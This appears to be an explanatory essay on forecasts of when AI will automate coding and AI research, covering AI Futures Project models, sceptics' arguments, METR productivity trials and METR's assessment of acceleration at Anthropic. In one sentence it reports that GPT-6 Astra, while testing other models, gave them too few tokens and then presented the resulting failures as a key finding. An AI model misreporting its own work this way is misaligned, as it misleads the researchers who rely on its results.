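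The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed (uplift minus one) therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of the jump was due to Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. This estimate still holds if staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, but it is too short if they exaggerate more as they grow keener on the tools. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

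### Combining the methods and allowing for error

Each forecaster gives each anchor a weight, and the probability of an AC by any date is the weighted average of the three anchors' probabilities. Suppose the chance by some date is 60% using uplift, 50% using time horizon and 20% using revenue, and the weights are 50%, 25% and 25%. The combined chance is 0.5 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 20% = 47.5%. If the anchors give different dates, the combined distribution is wide, even if each anchor gives a narrow range.

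With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three anchors gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. This is a weak reason for confidence because one person chose all the inputs, the rest of the simulation is the same for each anchor, and the same recent advances in AI affect all three trends. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, though Lifland had seen the result of the simple uplift calculation. They acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing.

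Forecasters also have to allow for mistakes they have not found. For example, versions before August's left out the time it takes to train a new AI model before better algorithms can have any effect. Lifland allows for such mistakes by moving the forecasting model's date later. In April 2025 he chose 2030 although his preferred method gave December 2028, and he came to think 2030 looked more accurate. In December 2025 he moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 because of undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He made a similar adjustment in August.

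Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which is roughly equivalent to assuming an 11–14% chance that the model is wrong in a way that rules out an AC before those dates. Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier, because events since *AI 2027* was published suggested a date of mid-2027.

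These were their forecasts for an AC in August 2026, after adjustment:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown, for instance. Earlier forecasts did not make clear whether they assumed this, and the forecasters had not all made the same assumption. The forecasters use the same model and largely agree on the earliest plausible dates, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 90% dates are 40 years apart.

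Their medians have moved in both directions since *AI 2027*:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 (AC) | late 2029 | 2032 |
| Early 2026 (AC) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 (AC) | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December forecasts gave later dates mostly because the model had been repaired, whereas the earlier dates in 2026 came mostly from new evidence. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizon from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast for the AC about six months earlier.

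Lifland's median returned to 2030, but for an easier milestone, because an AC need not be as fast or as cheap as a superhuman coder. For the same milestone, his August 2026 forecast was still later than the one he gave with *AI 2027*.

### Grading AI 2027

Because *AI 2027* made many dated predictions, forecasters can also measure how far events lag behind the scenario and stretch the rest of its timeline in proportion. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging across individual predictions gives 75%, which they considered a worse guide. By August, with more data, their estimate was 70–90%.

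| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The grade for time horizon depends on the curve used for comparison. The 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the authors' public graph. titotal had noticed that this curve did not come from the model, and the authors later found an error in the code that drew it.

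Lifland and colleagues say their largest error was in forecasting how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey question they had chosen to track this showed no increase. In the scenario, China had also merged its AI projects by mid-2026 and given them priority for computing power, which does not seem to have happened. The scenario's leading American company was secure against criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but Lifland and colleagues doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI is.

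The scenario was more accurate about the gap between the best Chinese and American models. It estimated a gap of about six months, compared with about four months on the ECI. It was also broadly right that AI assistants for everyday errands would struggle to find users in 2025 while coding agents began to change programmers' work.

In the scenario, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication. This would take 32 months at 65% of the scenario's pace, until December 2027, or 28 months at 75%, until August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, and when they allowed for this, their February estimate moved to mid-2028.

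Stretching the scenario like this assumes that its later events will be delayed in the same proportion as its earlier ones. But the predictions graded so far cover a period when AI did only a small part of AI research, so they mostly test how well the authors extrapolated existing trends. The scenario's move from automated coding to superintelligence within a year depends on the feedback between AI and research. Before 2025, that feedback was too weak for Kwa to test even the simpler model against past data.

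## The case for a slower arrival, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that developers can improve present methods until they produce strong AI, and that systems that do better on tests will also do better at real work. Sceptics dispute both assumptions. Other critics accept that AI may soon be extremely capable, but expect it to take decades to change the economy.

### A missing ingredient

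Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence by growing larger. He thinks a machine needs a model of how the world behaves to plan, and that text contains too little of what people learn by watching and acting. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, language models were correctly answering questions about such situations.

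LeCun also argues mathematically that a language model's answers are less likely to be right the longer they get. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of introducing an error the model can't recover from, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right 0.005% of the time. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. If a checker catches every bad step and the model tries again, it can complete 10,000 correct steps in about 11,100 attempts, even with a 10% error rate.

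Mathematicians have such a checker in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is about 250,000 pages long. Zvi reports that the Lean community has verified it, and a system that let its errors accumulate could not have written it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks are unreliable unless they are combined with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In a 2022 open letter to Elon Musk, he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029: explain what is happening in a film, reliably answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. He offered to concede if AI managed three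 of them. His prediction about cooking still looks likely to hold, but the one about proofs doesn't, now that Claude has helped to write a quarter of a million pages in that form.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it did not mean AGI had arrived. Alpöge guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Biology and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not generalise to much else.

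The objection about human guidance applies less to the Navier–Stokes problem, which AI agents solved in 88 hours. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software. The point about checking is stronger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, expects the methods to work on "anything you can definitely test", but he counts making better AI as testable. The dispute is therefore partly about how much of AI research can be tested. Anyone can time a training run to see whether a change made it faster, but it takes much longer to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing.

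Marcus counts Lean as symbolic AI, so by his account the proof came from the kind of neural-symbolic combination he recommends. That supports his view of how to build AI but weakens the case for a late arrival, since developers could add symbolic AI to their existing models. What LeCun says is missing may be harder to add, if AI needs it. The proofs provide no evidence about that, or about whether AI can learn a job over several months, do manual work, or notice that it has set up an experiment badly.

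### From tests to work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested the last of these. They gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

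Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work. But a low acceptance rate is weak evidence that AI is far from doing the job. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently 90% of the time, it completes 12% of tasks without a fault. At 99%, it completes 82%. An employer who needs faultless work would see little benefit until the model met each requirement very reliably, and then a large benefit within a short time. Basic chart-making has already reached this point. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

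The best-known evidence that test results exaggerate AI's usefulness comes from a randomised trial by METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers. The programmers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

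The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour. So a model that could do many tasks of roughly this length on its own still slowed down people who knew their code very well. Becker and colleagues warn that several of the likely causes are specific to this setting. For example, the projects had strict quality standards, and only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before.

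METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, contributed more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results METR (2026) published in February, with each change in time converted to uplift, which is 1/(1 + change).

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
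| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR considers the later results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

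One participant in METR's trial said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that each take two hours without AI and 4% less with it. AI would cut the total almost in half, from 38 hours to 19.3. If the developer kept the long task out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of 4%.

Selection may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. But selection may not be hiding a huge speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, adjusted the second trial's results for missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of only 20%, even with assumptions chosen to favour a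 large effect.

People report far larger gains when asked. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. The median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that would have taken a long time but don't matter much, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their own work.

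A simpler design gives everyone the same task, so nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 matched the Opus group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the comparison is between two models, it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI. The task also had a clear measure of success, and AI does best on such tasks.

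Faster programmers do not necessarily make a company more productive. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30%, but the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues took longer to review the extra code and sent more of it back.

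A bottleneck like this limits the total gain. If writing code is half the work and AI makes it 30% faster, output rises by 13%. If AI wrote code instantly, output would only double. But the study doesn't show that the bottleneck will last, because companies can also automate the review and the data predate the models of mid-2026.

### Slow adoption

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society over decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan distinguished four stages: the invention of a method, the products built on it, their early adoption, and the slow adaptation of organisations to them. Each stage takes time, and the later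 ones depend more on people than on the technology.

Electricity is the standard precedent for slow adoption. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. Many owners had replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work.

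AI is spreading faster than that, but its use is still shallow. Early figures that Narayanan cites show 40% of American adults using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, it would save less than 1% of all working time. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. In Gallup's third-quarter survey, 53% of employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In November the economist Jason Furman described the signs of productivity gains as "debatable and not large". This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect four years after ChatGPT's release.

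According to the publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan also points out that in 2025 fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of paying ones, used its more capable reasoning models on a given day. He takes this as proof that changing people's habits is the real bottleneck. But Sam Altman said those shares rose to 7% and 24% within days of the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which automatically determines when to use reasoning. Software companies can sometimes remove a bottleneck by changing a default setting, which the owner of a steam-powered factory could not do.

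Most of this argument concerns AI's effect on the economy, not the date when AI matches top experts. Slow adoption would delay that date if AI companies earned too little to pay for computing power, but so far their revenue has exceeded forecasts while coming from a small share of the world's work.

AI companies may also be able to automate their own research while most other businesses have barely changed, because they don't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise or regulators to catch up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short snippets of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. METR examined the company between August and October 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier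 pace, though Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own in October.

Narayanan has answered this reply in different ways. In the O'Reilly interview he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would be no exception to slow diffusion. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and gave recursive self-improvement as an example, though he said he was not very worried about it. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) a research organisation that will study both the prospects of recursive self-improvement and the bottlenecks. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

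### What a median after 2035 requires

Researchers can doubt present methods without predicting a late date. LeCun wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and Marcus's November essay gives no date. The forecasts with medians after 2035 come mostly from groups, such as the surveyed researchers whose median for high-level machine intelligence was 2047 and the expert panel whose median for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Both groups answered before the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

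Sarma and colleagues name two developments that should make people with long timelines reconsider. One is AI that completes software projects of several weeks without help. Opus 4.6 arguably did this when it rebuilt existing software in the MirrorCode test, although it had the original program's behaviour to copy. The other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research, which is much harder for outsiders to observe.

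By the AI Futures Project's uplift calculation, putting the Automated Coder (AC) after 2035 requires assuming that coding uplift will grow slowly. Suppose uplift was only 1.2 in August 2026, close to the result for METR's returning developers, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes 6.6 doublings. For that growth to last until 2036, each doubling would have to take 17 months. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. On those figures, the extra value doubled in about seven months. Respondents to such surveys exaggerate the level, but they would have to exaggerate the growth as well for a date after 2035 to be plausible.

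Sceptics have a better reason to expect a late date if uplift stops growing. If AI can do 90% of a programmer's work instantly and none of the rest, uplift can't exceed 10. An uplift of 20 requires AI to do at least 95% of the work. So if present methods lack something that a tenth of the job depends on, uplift will grow quickly for a while and then level off well short of an AC. Every uplift measured so far is far below that ceiling, so we can't tell from these measurements whether the ceiling exists.

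## Forecasting from measured acceleration of AI research, autumn 2026

Forecasters care about uplift because faster research should make AI improve faster. By autumn 2026 there was enough data to look for that effect directly, by comparing the recent pace of progress with the earlier pace and estimating how much of the difference AI had caused.

Earlier evidence was indirect. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the company's staff survey weak evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR asked for indicators that would give earlier warning. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, on standard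 economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's productivity. Kwa was working from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, but a company can merge that much more code without improving its models any faster.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides the most direct evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, according to Chan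 and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic did, however, give METR free use of its models.

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all the evidence it had seen, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

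Part of the estimate depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that hard to maintain. A LessWrong user replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the data well. On this reading, part of the gain was a one-time jump, so a forecaster should extrapolate a smaller acceleration, though still a large one.

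When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. As explanations, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guessed that AI caused "perhaps about 80 percent" of the current acceleration, in Bot Mutiny's words. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

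Readers can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order not to help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The 1.9 is therefore a measurement with a published interval, while the 80% is the judgement of a few people who saw much more than anyone else outside the company. (One of them had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.)

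Anthropic had reached a similar figure itself. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two. The company considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The agreement shows that METR did not exaggerate the company's numbers, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both estimates rest on Anthropic's data.

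### A speed-up that OpenAI had first

The best alternative explanation, from the blogger Nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, he points out that the industry's best ECI score also began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI likewise found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of those models. Nobody attributed that speed-up to coding agents, which were not good enough then. OpenAI's models produced the 2024 speed-up, while Anthropic's scores kept to their old trend until late 2025, then also began rising about twice as fast.

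This would explain why METR's figure for all developers is lower, since its baseline period already includes OpenAI's faster progress. It would also change the forecast, because the slope should stay at its current level if Anthropic moved once to a better way of training, but keep getting steeper as the models improve if AI's help is the cause. Nostalgebraist reads Anthropic's scores as roughly straight lines before and after the break, but a year of noisy scores can't rule out a curve. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current pace to AI. That is a reason to prefer METR's explanation for readers who trust its judgement, but there is little public evidence for deciding between the two.

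Revenue can also give a false impression of acceleration. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose, even if neither company grew faster.

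### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, as Decrypt reported in October in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

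The two statements may both be true. In the research-feedback equations behind the AI Futures Model and Kwa's simpler model, ideas get harder to find, so research output has to keep growing to hold the pace steady. AI could supply much of that growth without the index showing any acceleration. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work. Either way, forecasters can't use a company's statement that AI contributes a lot to its research to determine whether its progress has sped up.

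On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

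Nobody has a reliable way to convert loss into ability, so that does not mean AI improved seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Nearly all the progress between the two came from later stages of training. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. During the period, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it concedes that the test sample was small.

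The steeper slope since February may also reflect the end of a delay. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, solving the problem in early 2026 allowed two years of ordinary human research to take effect at once and let OpenAI use computing power it had been unable to exploit. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model released around the time of the break in similar terms. Averaging the two slopes over the four years gives a fall of roughly 0.045 a year, twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one. If gw is right, that average is a better guide to the next few years than the slope since February.

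The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indices did not. On 5 December, METR researchers offered the hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which would affect the indices but not the loss. A day earlier, Kaplan had released Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), giving outsiders a second company's curve to study.

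### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, and Cotra (2026) worked out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra first assumes that AI's help speeds up only the algorithmic part of effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. For overall progress to be *s* times as fast as before, algorithms must improve *s* + (*s* − 1)*r* times as fast, where *r* is the old logarithmic growth rate of training compute divided by that of algorithmic efficiency. With Epoch AI's estimates of fivefold growth a year for compute and tenfold for algorithms, *r* is 0.7, so doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to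 improve 2.7 times as fast. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Her second step separates labour from the computing power used for experiments, and assumes that the two matter equally:

research output = labour^½ × research compute^½

If research compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in output, so a 2 to 3 times increase requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

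The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed after several months is about 10, but says it could be substantially more or less.

An uplift of 10 here means that every researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, meetings and thinking included. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since teams waste time on coordination. Ryan Greenblatt used a similar definition in April in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. At the time, he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even 4. By the autumn, the company's staff were informally reporting about 12. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own figure, but people have overestimated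 their uplift before.

The table repeats the first two steps for the range of speeds that METR considered plausible, using Epoch AI's growth rates and attributing all of the acceleration to AI. The last column drops the assumption that research compute stays on its old trend.

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift, research compute on its old trend | Labour uplift, research compute rising in step with labour |
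|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 times | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 times | 2.7 times | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 times | 4.4 times | 19 | 4.4 |

That last column reflects an objection from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI made researchers much faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, because they would otherwise run out of it. (METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is separate.) Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If labour and compute rose by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the logarithmic gain in research output. If a fifth of the acceleration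 had other causes, as METR guessed, AI's share would be 0.8 × 55% = 44%.

On this view, AI still made the extra computing power worth buying. But a company can't multiply its research compute as easily as it can run a better model, so the acceleration would be harder to keep up.

The weight given to labour matters even more. Kwa's model used an exponent of about 0.2 for labour. If research compute stayed on its old trend, algorithms would improve 2.7 times as fast only with a labour uplift of about 140 times (2.7⁵). Nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift that large. Either labour counts for more than Kwa assumed, or something other than labour caused much of the acceleration.

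Cotra expects uplift to keep rising with capability, and warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project's August method, in which an Automated Coder corresponded to a coding uplift of 20, helps explain why. Going from an uplift of 10 to 20 takes little more than one doubling of the extra speed, or about five months at the pace Kokotajlo assumed.

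### Keeping only the simulated futures that fit

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues revised their August forecasts. They took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.) That put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, they had judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

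They then used the measurement to update the AI Futures Model. They discarded every simulated future in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match METR's estimate, and took the forecast arrival dates from the remaining ones.

This is Bayesian updating by brute force. Bayes' theorem says that the probability of a set of inputs, given the evidence, is proportional to their probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of the evidence if those inputs are right:

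P(inputs | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | inputs) × P(inputs)

Drawing the inputs at random accounts for P(inputs), because likely values are drawn more often. Filtering sets P(evidence | inputs) to one for simulations that match the evidence and to zero for those that don't. The remaining simulations are a fair sample of the futures that are still possible, provided that the model is right and the measurement is accurate.

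The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) among the survivors was February 2027, three months after the forecast. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
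| Extrapolation of the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the uplift staff report | Mid-2028 |
| A small model of Tom Davidson's, if software alone can sustain the feedback | Some time in 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertain inputs. The dates for uplift per ECI point depend on whether AI was already helping noticeably a year ago. Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make the true date earlier. Staff may also exaggerate their uplift, which would make it later.

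The model's date moved later when Lifland and colleagues added a second filter, requiring AI's contribution to have been 1.2 in May. Most of the futures that reach 1.7 by November climb more steeply than that, so those that remained were slower. Even so, going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means that the extra speed grew 3.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every three months.

In August, Kokotajlo expected a SAR sooner than the rest of the group did, giving even odds that one would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors think one will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will follow before 2028. They name METR's report as the largest single reason.

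### An unlikely future, or a wrong model?

Before the revision, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI's contribution would reach 1.7 by November, so the filter kept fewer than 400 of every 10,000 simulated futures. One of those unlikely futures may be the real one, but such a low probability for something that then happened is also a reason to doubt the model.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone had 80% confidence in the model in August, and that the alternatives to it gave such an acceleration a 30% chance. The probability that the model is right falls to

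(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 35%

The model, previously judged probably right, is now probably wrong, and the February date holds only if the model is right. Filtering can't reveal this, because it compares the model's simulated futures only with one another. If the model's structure is wrong, filtering keeps whichever extreme inputs happen to reproduce the observation. In the typical surviving future, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training on its own.

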